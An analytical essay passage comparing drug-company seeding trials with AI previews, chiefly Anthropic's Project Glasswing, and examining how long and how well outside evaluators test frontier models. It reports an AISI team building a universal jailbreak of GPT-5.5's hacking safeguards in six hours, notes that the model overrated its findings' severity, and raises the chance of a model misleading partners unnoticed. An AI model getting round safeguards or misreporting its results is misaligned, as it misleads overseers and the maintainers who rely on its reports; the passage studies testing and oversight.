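The critics again had a stake in the matter. MDedge reported that Krumholz and Egilman were paid consultants for plaintiffs suing Pfizer over gabapentin, and that Ross was an unpaid consultant in the same litigation. That is a reason to read their interpretation with some care, though people outside the litigation probably would not have had the documents.

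### Whether running a trial changes prescribing

Merck and Parke-Davis evidently believed that taking part in a trial would change what doctors prescribed. Their tracking is weak evidence that they were right, because a company may pick doctors it already expects to win over, and because marketing staff like to report success.

Better evidence comes from a Danish study, *How conducting a clinical trial affects physicians' guideline adherence and drug preferences* (Andersen and colleagues, 2006), which compared general practitioners who had run a company's trial with others who had not. Running the trial significantly increased the sponsor's share of the drugs the doctors prescribed for the disease, as *Clinical drug trials in general practice* (Brænd, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) reports. Their adherence to treatment guidelines did not change significantly.

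The company in the Danish study paid doctors $800 for each patient they enrolled. Brænd and colleagues put this at about a third of the median payment in Norwegian trials, so the shift did not require unusually high fees. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* suggests two other causes, which are that doctors become familiar with the drug and unknowingly become personally invested in its success.

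Andersen and colleagues did not assign doctors to the trial at random. Doctors who agree to work with a company may already be starting to favor its products, which could explain some of the change. But if the effect is real, it should not depend on whether the trial was a sham, because a doctor who helps with an important and honestly run trial also learns how to use the drug, meets the company's staff and hopes for a good result. Almost any trial in ordinary medical practice could lead to more prescriptions for a company's drug, which makes seeding trials much harder to identify.

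### Recognising a seeding trial from outside

Sox and Rennie advise suspicion of a study that has no control group or no blinding, enrols far more patients than its question seems to need, follows a chronic disease for only a short time, or tests a drug already on the market. They say that none of these signs is very specific, but that review boards should start asking questions when a study has several.

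STEPS had most of them. ADVANTAGE was harder to recognize as a seeding trial because it had a control group and proper blinding. A reader would have had to notice that three months is short for an osteoarthritis trial and that 600 investigators is a lot for a study of how many patients stop taking a painkiller.

Outsiders can find signs of a seeding trial without internal documents. Brænd and colleagues searched the Norwegian medicines agency's archive for trials from 1998 to 2007 and found 196 that involved general practitioners. The median trial had five general practitioners, but the "On-demand Nexium Evaluation" (ONE) had 402. It tested Nexium, a heartburn drug that was entering a crowded market.

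| | ADVANTAGE | STEPS | ONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Vioxx | Neurontin | Nexium |
| Doctors | 600 | 772 | 402 |
| Patients | 5,557 | 2,759 | 2,500 planned |
| Patients per doctor | about 9 | under 4 | about 6 |
| Comparison drug | naproxen | none | ranitidine |
| Blinding | double-blind | none | none |
| Internal documents on its purpose | public | public | not public |

ONE had other odd features. Doctors first gave every patient a high dose of Nexium, and only those who responded went on to the comparison with ranitidine, an older drug. This made a result favouring Nexium more likely. Heartburn is common, so it is unclear why the company needed 402 doctors to find 2,500 patients, and neither the protocol nor the resulting papers explained why.

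Other features of ONE are less typical of a seeding trial. The payment of €750 per patient was in the lowest quarter for the trials Brænd and colleagues studied, and the trial produced three published papers, whereas seeding trials often go unpublished. Brænd and colleagues could not find out whether the marketing department had run it. They conclude that ONE had several characteristics of a seeding trial, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. Both the regional ethics committee and the medicines agency had approved the trial without major comments.

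### Forty-one suspected trials

In *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*, Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016) tried to identify such trials systematically. They took 194 randomised drug trials published in six leading general medical journals in 2011. Six raters, all clinical research experts or journal editors, first discussed 24 trials that at least one team member suspected. They agreed on six features to look for, including heavy involvement by the manufacturer, many sites with few patients each for a common disease, and abstracts that left out clinically relevant findings. Each rater then judged the trials separately, using the features as a guide rather than a scoring system, and the group met to discuss the unclear ones.

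The raters suspected that marketing had shaped 41 of the trials, or 21%. They were unsure about another 14 and did not suspect it in the remaining 139. Other researchers, who did not know these classifications, then recorded the details of each trial.

| | Suspected trials | Cleared trials |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of centres | 171 | 13 |
| Median patients randomised per centre | 9 | 37 |
| Median months to recruit patients | 19 | 32 |
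| Funded by the manufacturer | 100% | 37% |
| Manufacturer involved in the design | 83% | 19% |
| Doctors blinded to the treatment | 83% | 53% |
| Safety results in the abstract | 83% | 54% |
| Safety results in the main text | 100% | 84% |

The difference in the number of centres is striking, but the raters were looking for trials with many centres, so they were bound to find a difference like this. Barbour and colleagues admit that their approach was unavoidably circular. The same circularity affects the figures on the manufacturers' involvement.

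The suspected trials were often better reported on blinding and safety than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect from sham research. The two groups also had similar scores for clinical relevance in a database that rates studies for clinicians. One likely explanation is that a large company can afford good statisticians and professional writers, and that a trial meant to persuade doctors has to look sound to them. A paper can also report some safety results and omit others, as the *Annals* paper on ADVANTAGE did.

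Barbour and colleagues then tested whether the recorded details alone could separate the groups. They used cluster analysis, which sorts items by similarity, and left out the raters' judgments. With two clusters, 36 of the 41 suspected trials were in the same one, but so were 33 of the cleared trials and 10 of the uncertain ones. Suspected trials therefore made up less than half of the 79 trials in that cluster. A standard measure of how distinct the clusters were came to 0.28, well below the 0.5 that the researchers had required, and using more clusters didn't help.

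The details were of some use, since a suspected trial was almost four times as likely as a cleared one to land in that cluster. Falling in the cluster would be a reasonable ground for a closer look but a poor one for an accusation, especially since the labels were only the raters' opinions.

There are other reasons for caution. The raters knew which journal each trial came from. Two of them edited journals in the sample, *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. Neither rated trials from their own journal, but the group suspected none of the 19 trials in those two journals. Ross, also a rater, had consulted for plaintiffs in both the Vioxx and the Neurontin litigation. The editors of the four journals with suspected trials disagreed that marketing had played a key part in any of them, and said the research was important. They declined to share the peer reviewers' reports, citing confidentiality. Only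 18% of the suspected trials' authors answered a survey. Barbour and colleagues say conclusive proof would require confidential company documents, which they didn't have.

### Marketing functions and marketing-related features

Matheson (2017), in *Marketing trials, marketing tricks*, argued against Barbour and colleagues that marketing trials are not a separate group, because nearly all trials that drug companies fund help with marketing in some way. He distinguished a trial's marketing functions (the commercial purposes it serves) from its marketing-related features (choices in framing, design or reporting that the company made with sales in mind).

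A trial can serve marketing by familiarising doctors with the drug, which is called seeding. It may also supply data for advertising, keep influential specialists in touch with the company, generate publicity at conferences, and build enthusiasm among the company's own staff. Matheson thinks that, of these functions, only seeding necessarily harms the science. A company that stands to lose billions if a promising drug fails its main trial may run that trial rigorously, report it objectively, and still use the results in its marketing.

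The way a trial is designed and reported can mislead a reader. A company might compare its drug with a badly chosen dose of a competitor's, pick an outcome that makes its product look good, bury an unwelcome result, or write a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Some of these biases are deliberate and others unconscious. Matheson worries most that sound science and subtle spin occur in the same study, which makes the results "harder to evaluate, but easier to sell".

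On this view, the figure of 21% overstates the amount of worthless research in leading journals, since most of the suspected trials addressed real questions, but it understates the amount of marketing.

Matheson supports this by reanalysing the same data. Manufacturers were the only funders of 68 of the 194 trials. These 68 had a median of 111 centres and nine patients per centre, about the same ratio as ADVANTAGE. He infers that seeding is widespread in company-funded research.

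That may be so, but the ratio is weak evidence of intent. Matheson himself gives innocent reasons for using many centres. Recruitment goes faster, some countries license a drug only if their own citizens took part in the main trials, and researchers may need an ethnically diverse group of patients. A company could add a clinic for any of these reasons and still gain a doctor who is used to its drug. In Matheson's terms, the trial would then have a seeding function whether or not anyone designed it for seeding.

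Matheson's other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that an academic was the lead author of all 70 papers that listed both academics and employees of the drug company as authors. Yet the companies had usually helped to design, analyse and write up the trials they funded, so readers would tend to underestimate their role. He calls this "attributional spin". Lisse's account of the ADVANTAGE paper is an unusually frank description of how this can happen.

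Barbour and colleagues thought an average reader would struggle to identify a trial shaped by marketing. Matheson goes further, saying that even experts often can't spot the tricks from the published paper. His remedies include access to the full trial data and a checklist requiring authors and companies to state the study's commercial purpose.

### How common they are

Estimates of how common seeding trials are vary widely, mostly because researchers count them differently. Martineau (2023) identified 8 of the 18 published large antidepressant trials as possible seeding trials. Kang's team screened nearly 34,400 industry-funded trials that had posted results on a public register, in seven fields of medicine where researchers had already documented seeding trials, and flagged 204 (0.59%).

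Barbour and colleagues found a rate about 35 times as high as Kang's. They read each paper and used their judgement, and they looked in journals that publish many large company trials. Kang's team relied on features recorded in a register, such as few patients per site and little independent oversight. Kang says the lower figure may be an underestimate because these criteria catch only the most identifiable cases. He also warns that the markers call for closer scrutiny but are not proof, since a trial of a drug already on the market may have few patients per site because patients are hard to recruit.

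ADVANTAGE and STEPS can't show how common seeding trials are, because they aren't a random sample of company trials. They came to light because plaintiffs sued over the drugs, and documents from lawsuits over other drugs might show more such trials or none. Psaty guessed that seeding is "standard practice" at some level and that the public hears of it only through litigation. That is plausible, since seeding trials could be common and stay hidden, but nobody can confirm it without more company documents.

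### Judging the question instead of the motive

Sox and Rennie expected that most sponsors, if asked whether a study was a seeding trial, would claim a scientific purpose, and that the claim would be hard to disprove. They still thought review boards should ask, because a company might hesitate to lie when its e-mails could surface years later.

But they also doubted whether intent was the right test. If a trial is large enough to answer an important open question, it may be worth doing even if the sponsor mainly wants to sell more of the drug. If previous trials have already answered the question, or should have, the trial won't be useful even if the sponsor's motives are good. They suggested that doctors should think more about whether patients need the answer than about why the company wants the trial.

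Barbour and colleagues support this with the example of the ISIS-2 trial, which tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on people having heart attacks. Earlier trials had already convinced the researchers that the drug worked, but they ran a large new one because it was the most effective way to change what doctors did. Changing prescribing habits was a main purpose of the trial, as in a seeding trial, but the researchers were open about the question and the answer mattered to patients.

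Outsiders can also judge the merit of a trial's question from the protocol, before any patient enrols and without access to the company's e-mails. A committee of the Norwegian College of General Practitioners did this for years under a voluntary agreement with drug companies that dated from the 1970s. It read the protocols of planned trials and recommended the ones it found relevant and scientifically sound. It criticised the ONE trial and discouraged doctors from joining. Around that time it objected to several other trials that it thought were marketing, and from then on the companies largely bypassed it.

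## Partner previews compared with seeding trials

The Norwegian committee could judge a drug trial by reading its protocol, but a partner preview is not a study and needs no protocol. Outsiders therefore have to judge it by who takes part, its terms and what it produces.

Judged that way, partner previews look much like seeding trials. The developer selects the participants, who are mostly prospective customers. They get used to the product, and their praise reaches the public. The developer says the purpose is safety, much as Merck said the purpose of ADVANTAGE was science. If all five premises hold, a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the preview is marketing as well.

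The comparison with seeding trials is hardest to make for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, because its participants have found and fixed real flaws in important software. It would be easier to make for a preview that produced only testimonials.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, together with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as able to outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers crash software or break into it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

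The partners were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

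On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it folded the project into a wider program with three access levels, and existing members moved to the least restricted one.

### The premises, one at a time

Many of the participants were prospective customers, and a few had closer ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud services through which participants could buy access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that by August the company was working with security companies to build the model's successor into products they sell. Other participants were less obviously prospective customers. The Linux Foundation supports free software, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity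 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Anthropic selected the participants. It says the June participants all had software whose failure could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible for a security project, but it also picks out some of the world's largest buyers of software tools. We therefore can't tell from it whether Anthropic was looking for organisations with critical software or for major buyers.

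The number of participants is less suspicious than it was in ADVANTAGE. Companies such as Cisco have to fix their own products, so a project to secure the world's software needs many organisations.

The terms also made it easy for partners to get used to the product. They had free credits, and they built up shared instructions and tools for using the model on their own code. The Danish study of general practitioners suggests that taking part can change people's habits even when the work is honest. Anthropic could easily measure the effect, because it bills by the token and already knows what its customers use. There is no sign that Anthropic treated usage as the project's real outcome, and no known document resembles Merck's award form.

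The partners' praise reached the public mainly through Anthropic. In May the company published a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which has the same main title as the launch statement. It reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Several partners had told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. Anthropic chose which remarks to print, and none criticised the model. Anthropic was franker about the volunteers who maintain open-source software, reporting that some had asked it to slow down.

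Anthropic said that Glasswing's purpose was to secure critical software before attackers had similar models. That is a safety purpose in a broad sense, but Anthropic did not say that its partners were finding out whether Mythos Preview itself is safe.

A fair amount of the analogy is accurate. Glasswing very probably has what Matheson would call a seeding function, but that doesn't determine whether its results are any good.

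### Whether the model can find flaws

Outsiders can check this claim best, because fixes to open-source software are public. Anthropic said that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model, looked up the fix and found that the surrounding code was about 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). His check confirms that the flaw was real and had gone unnoticed for a long time, but it can't confirm that the model found the flaw without human help, as Anthropic says it did in nearly all such cases.

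Anthropic can't publish the details of a flaw that is still open to attack, so it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from a full description of the flaw. Changing a single word of the description would change the hash. Once the details are public, anyone can follow the steps in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) to recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the description. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious, or even real. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it published the hash.

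Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists these totals for open-source software as of November 2. They include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without the firms' review | 3,225 |
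| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms Anthropic engaged confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Well over half of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through this review, partly because some maintainers asked for everything.

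Maintainers' own assessments can be much harsher. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The other nine were still awaiting assessment. Curl is one of 680 projects, so its results can't represent the rest, but they show how far report quality can fall below 94.2%.

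The model also overrates the severity of its findings. In the May report, outside reviewers confirmed the severity of only 62% of the findings it had rated high or critical. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, later compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Headline counts of "high-severity" flaws that rely on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high.

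### How the model did in independent tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In some of them, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

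AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the first simulation six times in ten and the second three times in ten. So "Mythos Preview" referred to at least two versions with noticeably different abilities.

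These results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended company. AISI also did not measure how well the model finds unknown flaws in large bodies of real code, which was how Glasswing's partners used it.

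The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the press has repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, though he gives no figures. The UK tests partly support him. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on easier, isolated tasks. It outperformed them only on long chains of actions.

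Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests the opposite. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

### How many flaws got fixed

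By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws remained, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded.

By November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The 90-day period no longer explains why the older flaws have no known patch. But many of the reports were probably recent, since the number of entries in Anthropic's public ledger more than doubled between September and November.

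Critics often give a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these numbers, attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only the ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows that maintainers have released a patch. On that broader count, patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 between VulnCheck's September and November posts, so fixing stalled far less than the ledger suggests. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its post.

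Maintainers have patched 12% of the reported flaws. That share is low, but it is a fairer measure of what Glasswing has done for open-source software so far than fixes divided by candidates. Even the higher number of fixes is small compared with the 37,966 candidates, most of which have had no outside review, and that ratio would make almost any project look bad.

Outsiders know much less about the partners' own software. Anthropic says partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that these figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

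The partners may well have fixed a larger share than the volunteers, because they control their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, so the result also suggests that companies could do much of this work without restricted access.

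### Whether defenders gained time

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. The patches show that defenders used the time, but the length of the head start depends on when attackers could have obtained a comparable model.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, the month Glasswing began. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged GPT-5.5's hacking skills to be similar to those of Mythos, if slightly worse. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using those skills, so attackers did not necessarily gain them at once. Still, after a few weeks the head start depended on how well those safeguards worked, as well as on Anthropic's restraint. Transformer also mentions an April leak of Mythos, which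 it took as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough to guard such a model.

There is some evidence that other people were finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck says that in another case, a company called AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. For those flaws, early access gave defenders little or no extra time. These cases also support Anthropic's main argument, since an attacker might find whatever a group of defenders can find independently.

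VulnCheck adds about 1,650 duplicates to this evidence, reasoning that flaws left waiting get found by someone else. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger entry marked "duplicate" as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are therefore little evidence of lost time, but they are a reason to discount the headline number. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger, and the unreviewed candidates may well contain many more.

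VulnCheck has also linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used, which it treats as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful project would also lead to few attacks, because attackers get less use out of a flaw that everyone has patched. A better test would be to take flaws that Glasswing found but that stayed unpatched for months, and count how many of them attackers discovered on their own.

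### Whether the model itself is safe

Glasswing's partners hardly tested the model itself. Anthropic expected them to scan code, probe compiled programs, protect devices and simulate attacks on their own systems. In all of these tasks, the partners would use the model to look for faults in something else.

The partners' success is a form of safety evidence, but it should raise estimates of the harm the model could do without strong safeguards. A model that can find thousands of holes in software for defenders can also find them for attackers. In its May report, Anthropic acknowledged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

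The partners couldn't say much about safeguards either. Anthropic had picked them because it trusted them, and they were doing legitimate work, so their experience shows little about what a determined criminal could get out of the model. They might have noticed if the model had misled them or gone beyond its instructions, but nobody has published how likely they were to notice, so the lack of such reports is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

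In October, Anthropic published some tests of the safeguards on its newer models. Todd reports that on a benchmark of complex hacking operations, the generally available model was blocked at the first prompt every time, while the version for approved defenders was blocked in 46 of 50 trials. These results are more useful evidence than any number of satisfied customers, because they could have come out badly. But they are the company's own results on a single benchmark. If the public version also had 50 trials, the safeguards' failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, and an attacker who kept rephrasing the request might succeed more often.

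### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known accusation that Glasswing was marketing. On the Core Memory podcast in April, he said that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trustworthy people. He compared Anthropic's message to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them "a bomb shelter for $100m".

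Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, which released its own model with similar skills that same month. He has issued frightening warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

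None of this makes him wrong, and people with less at stake agree that the announcement worked as publicity. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. Anthropic also had good reason to want publicity. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026), the June expansion came shortly after the company raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to go public.

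Willison nevertheless thought that giving trusted teams extra time justified keeping everyone else out. He pointed to programmers who had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said AI-written security reports had been laughably bad until about a month earlier, when open-source projects started getting real ones. Stenberg was spending hours a day on such reports and said many were very good.

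This is a good argument for taking the danger seriously but a weaker one for restricting this particular model, because Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg were talking about AI-written reports in general. If publicly available models were already producing good reports, attackers could use those models too. The AISI results partly address this weakness, since AISI doesn't sell models and found that Mythos Preview did better on long attacks than the other models it had tested.

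Altman's charge and Willison's defence can both be right. A warning can be accurate and also good for business. When it is both, the company doesn't have to choose between honesty and sales, so outsiders can't infer its motive from its actions.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a seeding trial, Glasswing didn't depend on hiding its purpose from participants. The partners knew what Anthropic was selling. The launch statement gave the price Anthropic would charge later, and a bank's head of security who accepts free credits understands why a supplier might offer them.

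Glasswing also had no patients. The closest equivalent is the maintainers, who receive the reports whether or not they want them. According to KIberblick, curl now takes reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. But lost free time is a much smaller harm than the heart attacks linked to Vioxx, and maintainers can often ignore a report. In October Anthropic also introduced a scanner that projects have to request (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

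Withholding a model costs sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from nearly all its customers, whereas Merck could sell Vioxx to anyone with a prescription while it courted its 600 investigators. This is some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, though it's hard to say how much. By August, Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with risky hacking work blocked, on general sale, so many of the sales were delayed instead of lost. Scarcity may also have made customers keener to buy.

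The most important difference is that the bugs Glasswing finds are worth finding for their own sake. The project produces patches, while a seeding trial produces a paper that is of little use to readers who can't trust the sponsor. The fix to OpenBSD protects its users even if Anthropic looked for the flaw purely to impress investors, and anyone who doubts the fix can read the code, as Willison did. The project meets Sox and Rennie's standard, which is whether the work was worth doing.

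### What should worry a reader

Anthropic presumably had the same motives for both halves of Glasswing, but the halves differ greatly as evidence. In the open-source half, the company published its counts, its definitions and a public ledger. This let Garrity show that Claude overstates severity, and it let KIberblick show that Garrity's count of fixes was too low. For the partners' half, the public has a total of 129,000 from an incomplete survey. That total may be accurate, but outsiders have no way to check it.

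There is therefore reason to worry when a preview's results reach the public only through the developer, when the developer counts what participants found but not what they fixed, or when it reports successes without saying how many participants it asked. A commercial motive makes these omissions more likely, but they weaken the evidence just as much when the developer means well.

Whether a preview supports claims about the model's own safety depends largely on whether anyone had the job of finding reasons not to release it. If nobody did, the preview can satisfy every participant and close thousands of security holes without anyone learning more about whether the model is safe to release.

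## What testers can find in the time and with the access they get

Unlike most preview partners, government institutes and contracted evaluators have the job of looking for reasons not to release a model. Whether they find any depends on how long they get, how much of the system they can see, and how closely the version they test matches the one that is released. These factors affect d, the chance that testing finds a serious flaw if there is one.

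### How long testers get

Developers and evaluators sometimes state how long a test lasted. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such statements from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. The table gives most of these durations and adds SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

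| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
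| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days |

These figures are approximate. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's work at 15 days, while METR's own report puts it at three weeks. Testers may also spend only part of their access period testing. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". The table omits many tests because nobody disclosed their length, so it may not represent the industry.

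According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table only partly supports this. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days in early 2026, but METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week to two or three weeks, and SecureBio got more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. Still, every window in the table is shorter than the 20 working days that are appropriate for most such tests under the EU's code of practice.

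Suppose a tester has a constant chance per hour of finding a certain flaw, and would need 60 hours on average. The chance d of finding it within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 33% for three eight-hour days and 86% for three 40-hour weeks. If the chance of a flaw was 30% beforehand and the tester publishes whatever the result, a clean result lowers it to about 22% after three days and about 5% after three weeks.

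This calculation overstates what short tests can find, because it assumes the expert can start looking in the first hour. Testers often have to connect their software to the model and adapt their tests first. If that takes a week, d is roughly zero for a three-day window.

More staff can make up for a short testing period, but only if the developer lets them use the model enough. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Computing budgets also affect what testers find. In its hacking tests of GPT-5.5, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, so that rate is better read as a minimum.

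### Six hours with GPT-5.5's safeguards

AISI also tested whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop people from using its hacking skills. It looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way around a model's safeguards that works for a range of forbidden requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to develop one. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools.

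Early access worked as it should here. Testers found a serious flaw before release, and OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. OpenAI had also collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, but the team that found the jailbreak had been assigned to look for one.

AISI then tried to check the repair, but the version it received had a configuration problem, so it could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model without that verification.

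OpenAI does offer other evidence that the repair worked. It ran separate campaigns with external red-teamers, and says the final configuration blocked every high-severity hacking jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. This mainly shows that old attacks had stopped working, and an attacker would look for a new one. Before the repair, AISI's experts needed six hours to find one. Readers can't tell from the system card whether finding another after the repair would have taken them six more hours or several months.

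Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It also accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. That seems fair to me, because AISI's strong evidence of weak safeguards came from testing an earlier version, and reveals almost nothing about the safeguards in the released model.

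SecureBio later had 19 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's updated configurations arrived on the twelfth day, which left a week to check the fix, the step that was missing earlier. With only eight days, testing would have ended before the updated configurations arrived.

OpenAI has also increased its own efforts, and reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Like a headcount of red-teamers, that figure measures only effort. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports a more useful measure, which is how often the model withstands every attempt as the attacker gets more of them. The attackers had played no part in training the model. The test left out the production safeguards, so it covers only one layer of protection, but an outside team could run the same kind of test before and after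 a repair.

### Testing the version that users get

Even without a configuration error, testers often work on a model that is still changing. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, both slightly different from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final one.

The differences can matter, as they did for AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company also saw differences internally, with some snapshots doing better on biological and chemical tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic therefore used the highest score from any snapshot when it assessed dangerous capabilities.

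This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating what a model can do, but it doesn't help an outsider who has seen only one snapshot. It also works less well for safeguards, because later training may weaken an early version's resistance to an attack. A tester can check for this by briefly testing the final model. AISI worked mainly on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, but later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

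### What testers can see

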